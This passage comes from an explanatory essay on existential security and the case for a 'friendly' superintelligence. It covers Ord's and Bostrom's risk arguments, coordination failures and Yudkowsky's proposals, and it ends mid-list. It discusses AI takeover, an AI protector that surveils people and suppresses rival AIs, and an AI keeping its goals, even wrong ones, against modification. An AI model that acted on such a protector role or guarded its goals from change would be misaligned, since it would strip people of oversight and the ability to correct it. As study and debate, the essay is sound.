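# Friendly AI as a route to existential security, and the case against relying on human institutions alone

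## What existential security means and how AI enters the argument

Existential security is a condition in which the risk of human extinction, or of some equally permanent disaster, is low and stays low. The philosopher Toby Ord first treated the idea in detail in *The Precipice* (2020), where he makes reaching that condition the first phase of a strategy for humanity's long-term future. Some writers expect states, treaties and scientific bodies to achieve it, given time. Others think those institutions will fail on their own and look to advanced AI with good goals to achieve it or help achieve it, though advanced AI is also one of the likelier causes of such a disaster.

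### Low risk that stays low

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), defining it as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Permanence matters most in this definition. Bostrom classes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as an endurable risk because humanity could eventually recover, though he adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe is *premature* extinction.

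Ord defines existential catastrophe much as Bostrom does, counting extinction, unrecoverable collapse and inescapable dystopia. Such a dystopia is a case of lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can change for a very long time. A dystopian regime that nobody could ever remove would therefore be an existential catastrophe even if everybody stayed alive, and a plan that kept humanity alive by creating such a regime would fail by its own standard.

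Existential security requires more than getting through one danger. *What is existential security* collects passages from Ord's book in which he distinguishes preserving humanity's potential from protecting it. Preserving it is like fighting the latest fire, while protecting it is like making changes so that fire never again poses a serious threat. A treaty that ended one arms race would preserve humanity's potential, but it would protect that potential only if it also made another arms race less likely, including one over a weapon nobody has thought of yet.

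Existential security is such a demanding standard because small risks add up over time. If the risk of catastrophe is a constant *r* each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Over a century, that is about 9.5% if the annual risk is 0.1%, and about 63% if it is 1%. Most people would consider both annual risks small, but over a long enough period any constant risk above zero makes a catastrophe almost certain. In Ord's example, a steady risk of 1% per century would give humanity another 100 centuries on average, which is about 5% of the time it has already existed.

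Existential security is possible if the risk keeps shrinking fast enough. If the risk is 1% this century and falls by a tenth every century after that, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on, Ord calculates that the chance of surviving over all future time is about 90.46%. In general, the chance of surviving for ever stays above zero only if the risks of all the centuries add up to a finite total. In Ord's example they add up to 10%, which is why the chance of survival is roughly 90%. The total is infinite if the risk is constant, or if it falls every century but levels off towards 0.5%. *What is existential security* is therefore slightly too generous when it accepts any indefinite downward trend as security.

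That essay also allows for a tiny, constant annual risk, because "for ever" is not really the relevant period. If the last stars die in a trillion years and the risk until then is 1 in 100 trillion a year, the total risk is about 1%. Either way, the target is a low total risk over the whole future. It need not be zero, and Ord thinks trying to reach zero could well backfire.

Ord gives two reasons for thinking that a continual fall in existential risk is less demanding than it sounds. Some work lowers the risk in many centuries at once, such as building a lasting institution to watch for existential risks, and there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to invent. These are reasons for hope more than evidence of a trend, and a risk that has fallen can easily rise again, as recent years have shown. In his update *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the risk from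 climate change was going down, while the danger of nuclear war had gone up since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Risk that builds up and risk run once

Ord thinks that natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions pose little existential risk beside the dangers that people have made for themselves. His diagnosis, which NTI's *Risky Business* traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity has acquired the power to destroy its world before acquiring the wisdom not to. On this picture the present is a time of perils: existential risk is high now, but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives a limited period. That joins a claim about the present to a forecast, and people can accept the claim without the forecast. (The philosopher David Thorstad has argued from a formal model that the case for cutting today's risk leans heavily on the forecast.)

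Dangers also differ in how they depend on time. Background risk accumulates for as long as humanity stays in its present condition, while transition risk arises once, in passing from one condition to another. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which calls these "state risk" and "step risk", credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Asteroids are a simple example of background risk. If nobody learns to deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029, so there is reason to eliminate the risk soon. A transition risk gives no such reason for hurry or delay, because its size depends on how people make the transition and generally not on how long they take. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk.

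A single technology can pose both kinds of risk. Humanity survived the arrival of nuclear weapons, but the danger from them has been accumulating ever since. The EA Forum entry suggests that most existential risk comes from transitions because most of it is man-made. That inference is loose, since nuclear war is man-made and is also the standard example of a background risk today. The distinction matters for AI too. If superintelligence ended other dangers and posed none of its own afterwards, humanity would only have to survive the transition to it, but if it brought a new chance of disaster every year, the risk would start accumulating again.

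### Friendly AI, superintelligence and the singleton

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, whatever its goals. A friendly AI is a superintelligence whose goals are reliably good for humanity; the term has little to do with a pleasant manner. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined it, and his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the design features that a benevolent AI would need. Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* describes friendly AIs as superintelligent agents that "reliably implement human values", and reports Yudkowsky's view that designers should build friendliness in from the start. People now more often use the term "aligned superintelligence", which is close in meaning. However, some of them call an AI aligned if it does what its developers intend, even if those intentions are bad.

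Many of the proposals for how such an AI would make people safe involve a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own rule and has effective control over the main features of its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine, provided that nobody was strong enough to threaten the machine or thwart its plans. Even a moral code could qualify if enough people held it and enforced it on one another. A singleton need not run daily life. Bostrom imagines a machine that maintains a few background conditions, such as basic security, and that the people living under it hardly ever notice.

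These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's leading example is the arms race, which can be ruinous for everyone but which no participant can safely leave on its own. The drawback is that everyone depends on a single singleton. When an ordinary state goes bad, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and better-run countries offer a model for reform. None of this would work under a bad singleton, and Bostrom thinks that a singleton, once formed, might be stable for ever. That stability makes a singleton attractive as a source of security, but it would also lock in a bad one.

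A singleton and a friendly AI can therefore each exist without the other. For example, a friendly AI might advise governments without ruling anyone.

### The argument in steps

In the case for friendly AI as a route to existential security, "unaided institutions" means states, treaties, international bodies, firms and scientific communities working without help from advanced AI.

1. Unaided institutions will not bring existential risk down to a low level and keep it there.
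2. Friendly AI could.
3. The danger of building friendly AI is smaller than the danger of going without it.
4. So humanity should seek to build it.

Writers who want a superintelligence as protector accept every step. Those who want to use AI to strengthen human institutions accept step 1, but reject step 2 if it means that an AI must replace those institutions as protector. Advocates of human restraint reject step 3, at least for now, because they think building superintelligence now is more dangerous than waiting. Sceptics about lasting security reject step 2 because they doubt that friendly AI or anything else could keep risk low permanently.

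Step 1 usually rests on the idea that safety from extinction is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they contributed, so people undersupply it. The step can hold even if institutions reduce the risk. They could halve it and still leave it far too high, or keep it near zero for fifty years and then fail to contain it.

People who try to build a friendly AI may end up with something else. Step 3 compares this transition risk with the background risk of waiting, so the answer depends on how long the wait is. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt carries a one-off 10% chance of catastrophe and that success would end all other existential risk. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting one year carries a hundredth of the attempt's risk, while waiting a century carries about the same risk as the attempt. If the background risk is 1% a year, waiting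 becomes more dangerous than the attempt within eleven years.

Someone can accept all of this and still want to wait, because the conclusion in step 4 leaves the timing of an attempt open. "Going without" could mean for ever or for twenty years. If an attempt becomes less dangerous as people work on making AI safe, a delay could be better than both an immediate attempt and a permanent ban.

### Good's opening sentence, and his second thoughts

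The argument predates the terms now used for it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

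Good gives no reason in his abstract why human survival should depend on building an ultraintelligent machine. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat writes that Good saw people facing the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, and believed that only better thinking could save them. This is Barrat's reconstruction, but it fits the dates. The paper began as talks in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and January 1963, according to its own note on its history, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces.

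By 1959, Good already knew that the machine might be dangerous. He wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that the explosion could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In his 1965 paper, he calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat fairly complains that people who quote the passage tend to leave out that condition. The condition is odd because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it, but it shows that Good's first version of the argument already contained the problem that friendly AI is supposed to solve. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues,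 also starts with Good's explosion and gives their institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from it.

By 1998 Good had changed his mind. The IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award that year and asked him for a biography. In it he quoted his old opening sentence, noted that he had written it during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction". His reason was that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he compared people to lemmings.

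Barrat is the only source for the story. He says he got a copy of the biography from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend of some thirty years. The wording of the passage, which Barrat prints verbatim, gives the story some support. It quotes two sentences from the 1965 paper, the opening one and a later one about man building the *deus ex machina* in his own image, and both appear in the paper's abstract. The report seems sound, but "suspects" is weaker than the complete reversal Barrat describes, and a few lines in an unread biography are not a worked-out position.

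In 1965, on Barrat's reading, Good thought people were handling their affairs so badly that they needed a machine to save them. In 1998 he still thought they were handling them badly, but he now expected rival countries to race to build the machine and lose control of it. Step 1 holds in both versions, but step 3 reverses, because the people who cannot stop an arms race would also be the ones building the AI. Distrust of institutions therefore supports the search for a friendly superintelligence only if there is also reason to think that those institutions, or somebody working without their notice, would build it well.

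## Why unaided coordination on existential risk is expected to fail

Good blamed international competition. Later writers have added several other reasons why governments, firms and scientists could fail to protect humanity, even though hardly any of them want a catastrophe.

### Safety as a public good

Suppose that a programme to prevent pandemics costs $100 billion and brings $1 trillion of expected benefit worldwide. A country that receives 5% of the benefit gains $50 billion, which is half of what it would spend if it paid alone. Only a country that received more than a tenth of the benefit would act alone. A country cannot charge foreigners for the protection, because they are safer whether or not they pay. Every government does best if another government pays, so the programme may never start.

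Bostrom argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that existential safety is harder to provide than most global public goods, because most of the people who would benefit have not been born yet. He adds that even a world state might capture only the small part of the benefit that goes to people alive now. A world government could therefore end free-riding between countries and still spend too little on existential safety. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, similarly argues in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or pay us to protect them.

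Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reply that a large country should pay anyway, for the sake of its own living citizens. They use the kind of cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety:

- From Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they derive a 17% chance per century, or about 1.85% per decade, of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people.
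- They propose a package of American measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost under $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package would save an expected 181,500 American lives.
- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.
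- About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are alive today.

The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. They claim that, across a huge number of worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand, which means removing about a twentieth of the decade's risk. That seems plausible, but the margin is not huge. If the true figure were half as large, the package would cost more than it was worth to Americans. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the margin very large. Leigh reports a similar result from the economist Charles Jones's model of AI risk alone. In some versions of it, spending 1% of GDP every year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

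If Shulman and Thornley are right that the United States would benefit from reducing existential risk even if it acted alone, free-riding between countries cannot explain why it spends so little on doing so. They look for the cause within the country, where many people would benefit from a safer world but few would gain by working for one, because a campaigner bears a large part of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit. Politicians also have little incentive to take up the issue. Citizens therefore face a public-goods problem too, but theirs is probably easier to solve, because a few people willing to work for others' benefit can change a national budget.

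Shulman and Thornley's reply has limits, which they partly acknowledge. A programme that cost $1 trillion and achieved the same 0.1-point reduction would be too expensive for the United States alone, and would need a coalition whose members could all try to free-ride. They also want governments to count what living citizens would pay on behalf of the unborn. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think could build extensive refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start again. However, the interests of future people would then count only as much as living people chose to pay for them.

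### Competition that punishes restraint

A competitor who holds back may lose to one who does not. In his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so the combined waste wipes out all the profits. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If everyone runs one, each farmer earns $700. A farmer who then switches his off earns $999, leaving the others with $699, and as more farmers do the same, profits fall back to zero. No farmer can then restore his profits alone, because running his filter again would cost him $300 and gain him $1.

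Alexander thinks much of history follows this pattern. Some people get ahead by sacrificing something they value, and the rest must copy them or go under, until nobody is ahead and the thing they valued is gone. He calls this process "Moloch", after the devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Bostrom had already argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that unchecked competition could gradually eliminate every kind of being that people care about, and that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

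In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease.

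Assadi sees three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between many actors, or a defensive advantage so strong that a community can safely ignore its competitors. If he is right that at least one of them is necessary, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

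Assadi offers no numbers. If each safeguard is as likely as not to be absent, the formula gives a minimum of 12.5%. Lowering the minimum to 1%, with equal odds at each step, requires each safeguard to be about 78% likely to appear, given that the earlier ones had not. This supports Assadi's conclusion that dismissing the possibility requires a lot of confidence about the distant future. An evolutionary future might not be an existential catastrophe, since Assadi defines it by the lack of choice and leaves open how good or bad it would be. The formula also sets aside the chance that humanity goes extinct first.

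Leigh argues in the Australian Treasury lecture that competing firms and states have strong incentives to build dangerous capabilities, which bring them profit or strategic advantage. They have weaker incentives to build defences, because defences also benefit their rivals.

Yet real fishers have done better than Alexander's imaginary ones. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage a shared resource without a state or private owner forcing them to, and Assadi retells her case of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s, the fishers there limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and then moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the system themselves. A fisher due at a good spot would presumably complain if he found somebody else there. Assadi adds that farmers in Switzerland and Japan have managed common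 land similarly for centuries.

Game theory helps explain why such arrangements can last. Suppose two states each gain 3 in every round in which both hold back and 1 in every round in which neither does, while a state that cheats while the other holds back gains 5. In a single round, a state gains more by cheating. But if the other state never holds back again, the cheater gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, so holding back yields more as long as the chance of another round is above one half.

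It is much less clear that this works for the gravest dangers. If cheating gave a state a decisive and permanent advantage, the state might keep collecting its payoff of 5 forever, with nobody able to punish it. If cheating caused a catastrophe, there would be no later rounds. States also find it harder than fishers to see what their neighbours are doing, and their promises are harder to enforce. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war over disputed resources. They could divide the resources 60–40 and avoid war, but the first country would then be stronger and could demand more. He mentions a proposal that states deposit large sums as security when they sign a treaty, which might help if they feared losing the money more than they wanted to cheat. Ostrom's cases show that Alexander's farmers are not bound to fail, but they are poor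 evidence about how rivals would act if they met only once, in secret, over something decisive.

### One mistaken actor is enough

Coordination can also fail among people who are not competing. Suppose that ten laboratories know how to make a dangerous pathogen and all want what is best for the world, but publishing the method would be a mistake. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With a hundred laboratories, it is about 63% even if each has only a 1% chance of error. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. The decision effectively falls to whoever most underestimates the danger. Shulman and Thornley see the same problem with AI, where, other things being equal, the developers who most underestimate a dangerous system's risks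 are the most likely to deploy it.

These figures assume that laboratories err independently, which may overstate the risk. Laboratories read the same papers and consult the same experts, and if all ten always made the same mistakes, the risk would fall back to 5%. People who know about the unilateralist's curse can also allow for it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that they defer to the group to some extent, for example by talking first or by acting only if a majority would agree. If publication needed six votes out of ten, the chance of a wrong decision would drop from 40% to about 3 in a million.

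The vote greatly reduces the risk, but only if it binds the laboratories that lose it. Without a binding vote, each laboratory would have to cut its own chance of error to about 0.5% to bring the total risk down to 5%. A unanimity rule creates the opposite problem, because any one state can block a good treaty. If each of ten states has a 5% chance of wrongly vetoing it, the treaty fails 40% of the time. The remedy for the unilateralist's curse is therefore an institution that can stop a lone actor without letting a lone objector stop everyone else, and states have generally been reluctant to submit to such institutions on security.

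### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks how bad failures of coordination could get if technology made destruction easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

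Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Luckily, a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery would have been enough. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the sacked physicists would have wondered why until some of them worked it out. An opponent of the ban might then have published the method. Once it was public, a small fraction of people, acting out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity, could have destroyed hundreds of cities.

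The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns.
2. There is no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
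3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom sets the threshold far short of extinction because a disaster of that size would already justify drastic precautions. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still think an existential catastrophe unlikely.

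He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different protection:

| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few want to | Policing that stops them beforehand |
| "Safe first strike" | Powerful states gain by using a devastating weapon first | Global governance strong enough to bind them |
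| "Worse global warming" | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | An agreement between states, and enforcement at home |
| "Surprising strangelets" (a physics experiment that destroys the Earth) | A technology has a hidden danger that its users misjudge | Caution by everyone able to use it |

The strangelet case is not a failure of coordination, because by Bostrom's definition the people in charge would go ahead even if they were properly coordinated. They would wrongly expect the benefits to outweigh the harms.

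Bostrom considers four ways of making a vulnerable world stable, and has limited hopes for two of them. Stopping all technological development would be close to impossible, and he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would help if only a few states had the dangerous technology, but would do little about easy-to-make nuclear weapons, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one malicious person or a million. He suggests that halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

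That leaves preventive policing and global governance. He thinks general protection would require both, because a treaty between governments would not stop a lone terrorist, and countries could still attack one another even if each had perfect surveillance within its borders. To show how far policing might have to go, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" (presumably an ironic name) with cameras and microphones. AI checks the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP.

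The obvious objection is that Bostrom's remedy would reduce liberty. He says almost nothing about this in the paper, but warns readers not to infer that he thinks the objection weak. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who describes what could happen under a totalitarian world government. Its rulers would have no other country that might show them a better way of life, and they could let their own society stagnate without falling behind anyone. Since an inescapable dystopia is itself an existential catastrophe, Bostrom's remedy could replace one existential risk with another. Whether the remedy is worth that risk depends on how likely a black ball is.

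Bostrom calls the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. History gives the sceptics some support. Bostrom attributes the absence of black balls so far to luck, but we would also expect it if they were very rare. He cannot easily explain it by a lack of survivors, because an event that killed 15% of people would leave 85% alive to report it. However, this history is only modest evidence about biological weapons or other new technologies.

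Less drastic measures could deal with dangers that people already foresee. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. These measures would restrict liberty much less than the Panopticon would. But they protect only against known dangers, and Bostrom argues for the stronger measures as protection against any dangerous technology that might be invented, including those nobody has foreseen.

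### No second attempt

Institutions usually improve by learning from their failures. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and regulators change the rules. Bostrom points out that this cannot work for an existential catastrophe, because nobody gets another try. People have to foresee the danger, win support for acting against a harm that has never happened, and get the precautions right the first time. He thinks few institutions can do this consistently, and that clumsy attempts may increase the total risk. For example, a government could exaggerate a speculative threat to justify attacking a rival, expanding its security services or restricting civil liberties.

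People are also bad at judging existential risks. In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky listed errors that psychologists had found in other settings, including overconfidence, hindsight bias and the tendency of bystanders to leave action to one another. Another is judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, which works poorly when the event has never happened. People also neglect scope. In one experiment he cites, they were willing to pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000. Extinction may distort judgment even more, since Yudkowsky suspects that it triggers "a different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child remark that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive.

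Questions about birds in oil ponds are very different from the decisions of a defence ministry, which can employ statisticians partly to correct such errors. Prompting also seems to reduce the errors. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that life in the future would be much better than today. Opinions that change so easily could presumably change back, but the errors do not look like a fixed limit of the human mind.

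Institutions can learn about extinction risk without an extinction occurring. Shulman and Thornley base their estimates partly on near misses and extrapolation from smaller disasters. Bostrom adds that serious thought about existential risk is quite new, and that a major catastrophe short of extinction might make people take the risk seriously, though he calls this the worst possible way for that to happen.

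### A tendency to fail

These arguments give good reason to expect coordination to fail often, but success is still possible. Coordination should be easiest where few actors can do the damage, cheating is visible, and one country gains enough to pay for protection by itself. Asteroid defence comes close, since Bostrom thinks any state with a space industry could build it. Coordination should be hardest where many people can do the damage cheaply and in secret, as they might with engineered pathogens.

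Step 1 of the argument for friendly AI may require only that institutions tend to fail, because existential security requires them to keep succeeding.

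## The case for a friendly superintelligence as protector

If people are unlikely to keep cooperating for thousands of years, one response is to build something that protects them even when they don't. The Singularity Institute, a research group Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, reasoned this way. In a 2010 paper for the institute, Yudkowsky and colleagues discuss a call by Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun, to restrict dangerous technologies worldwide. They answer that an AI smarter than people could eradicate diseases and avert the long-term danger of nuclear war. A treaty against building it would be hard to enforce, because people would want those benefits and whoever had the AI would gain an advantage over competitors. The institute therefore made friendly AI its main approach to the danger from AI.

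The paper spends only a few lines on this and gives no examples of treaties that failed. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, comes to a similar view less willingly. He thinks people should not build such machines until they can show them to be stable and obedient, but he also thinks the historical record gives little reason to count on restraint. The institute had not written off institutions altogether, since it also wanted research into international cooperation and ways of avoiding an AI arms race. (Now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it has since come to favour an international halt.)

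Friendly AI appealed to people who distrusted institutions partly because few people would have to agree to build it. Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) sorts strategies by how much cooperation they require. Some need everyone and fail if one group refuses, while others, such as passing a law, need a majority. A "local" strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to finish one task, and building a friendly AI could be such a task. One laboratory's mistake may be enough to cause a catastrophe, but on this view a friendly AI built by one careful laboratory may be enough to prevent all later ones.

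### How the protection would work

The mechanism depends on the intelligence explosion that Good described. Yudkowsky and colleagues expect the explosion to be fast, though they accept that a self-improving AI might meet diminishing returns as it used up the easy improvements. By the time somebody writes the software, there may be enough hardware to run many copies of it at high speed. They also doubt that human intelligence is near the limit, because humans are only the first species clever enough to build a technological civilisation, and possibly the least intelligent that could. If they are right, the first superintelligence would soon be far ahead of every government, company and rival AI. If progress is slower, several AIs of similar strength might appear together, and none could protect the world alone.

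A system with a large lead could watch for dangerous projects more thoroughly than any police force. In Bostrom's imagined Panopticon, AI checks the recordings and human officers investigate, but a superintelligence could do both. It might notice that five harmless-looking orders for laboratory equipment add up to a weapon, or that two published papers together contain the instructions for making a pathogen.

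A friendly superintelligence could also invent defences faster than attackers invent weapons. Suppose that a terrorist group takes a year to design a virus and that human scientists would need two years to find a treatment. An AI that could do two years of research in a day would find the treatment in a day. Factories would still need time to produce it, so the AI would do much better if it had prepared before the attack or controlled the factories. Some weapons may also have no good defence. If no invention could save a city from a nuclear explosion, the AI would have to stop people from building or launching the bomb, which would require some power over what people do.

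The same power could end dangerous competition. In Alexander's lake example, a farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 a month as long as everyone else keeps theirs running. A protector that detected this and fined him $300 would remove the incentive, and every farmer would keep earning $700. States could likewise disarm, knowing that the protector would catch any state that cheated. A world government that depends on living voters may spend too little on future people, but an AI whose goals included their welfare would protect them without payment.

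Above all, the protector would have to prevent another superintelligence with different goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues fear that such an AI would use up the energy and materials that people need to live, though they do not expect it to hate anybody. Since a rival that improved itself might catch up, the protector would have to stop it while it was still weak. Supporters care so much about which superintelligence comes first because an unfriendly AI could take over the world with the same lead that would let a friendly one protect it.

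For the protection to last, the AI must keep the same goals while it rewrites its own software. Yudkowsky and colleagues compare such an AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want to kill people. An AI that correctly foresaw the effect of changing its goals should likewise leave them alone, but it could still make a mistake. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine an AI making a million changes to its code. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of at least one corruption would be about 63%. Keeping the total to 1% would require a chance of about one in 100 million for each change.

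They hoped that engineers could give strong guarantees of this kind, because computer chips run code almost perfectly predictably. An engineer who inspects the chess computer Deep Blue cannot prove that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but might be able to show that it searches for winning positions. This reasoning applies to programs whose goals a programmer has written down, but today's leading AI systems are neural networks that learn from training, and nobody can yet read their goals in the same way.

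The Gandhi argument also applies to bad goals, since an AI with slightly wrong goals would have the same reason to keep them. But if the goals were right, the protector would have an advantage over any human institution, because it would still be pursuing them in ten thousand years. Governments change with elections, coups and the deaths of their leaders.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

A protector needs a more exact goal than "be good for humanity". In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) does not trust programmers to write one, because any list of moral principles would leave out most of what people care about. For example, an AI instructed only to keep people from harm might do so by taking away their liberty.

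He proposes that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his decision but not his "volition", which is to have the diamond.

The plan is called "coherent" because the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry that sets out Yudkowsky's later thinking, gives two examples. Almost nobody would want an AI to turn them into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people might never agree on the best pizza topping, so it should leave that choice alone. Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people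 share them, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.

Yudkowsky also suggested that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Preventing extinction should pass such a test easily, which makes this plan better suited to protection than to designing a Utopia. By the end of the essay he no longer wanted to build the rule in from the start, because it might leave humanity stuck with the programmers' first design.

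He intends the scheme as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated volition could replace with a legislature, a constitution or a different AI, or shut down. If people chose to keep it, he imagines a small set of background rules that anyone could learn and that would work more like laws of nature than regulations. Ageing is one such rule in the present world, and he would like to change it.

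Yudkowsky later came to think that all this is too difficult for anyone's first attempt. If AI with general human abilities is 20 years away or less, he thinks the first such system should be limited to a fairly simple "pivotal act" that removes the immediate danger. Coherent extrapolated volition would be left to a second AI. A machine built for one job would therefore protect people during the most dangerous period, and they would need to have agreed beforehand on what to do next.

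### The gardener and the nanny

Alexander ends *Meditations on Moloch* by asking humanity to put a "gardener" in charge of the universe, meaning something that promotes human values and is too strong for any competitor to displace. He wants it to end the process he calls Moloch. He takes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the idea that an AI could do this, but says little about how closely it would manage people's lives. He also expects some power to end up in control whatever people do, so refusing to install a gardener would only mean getting a worse ruler. This argument is persuasive if competition must end with a single winner, but farming spread through thousands of years of competition without making anyone ruler of the world.

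Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, wants a protector that leaves. He is an AI researcher who thinks that regulators are too slow to keep up with technology and that nobody knows how to build Yudkowsky's kind of friendly AI. If the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he expects that China and Russia would treat this as an opportunity more than an example. He therefore proposes a "mildly superhuman" AI to keep the world safe while people work out how to build something better. It would have:

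- access to powerful surveillance systems worldwide, and control of a huge number of robots;
- instructions to prevent technologies that threaten its work, and to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
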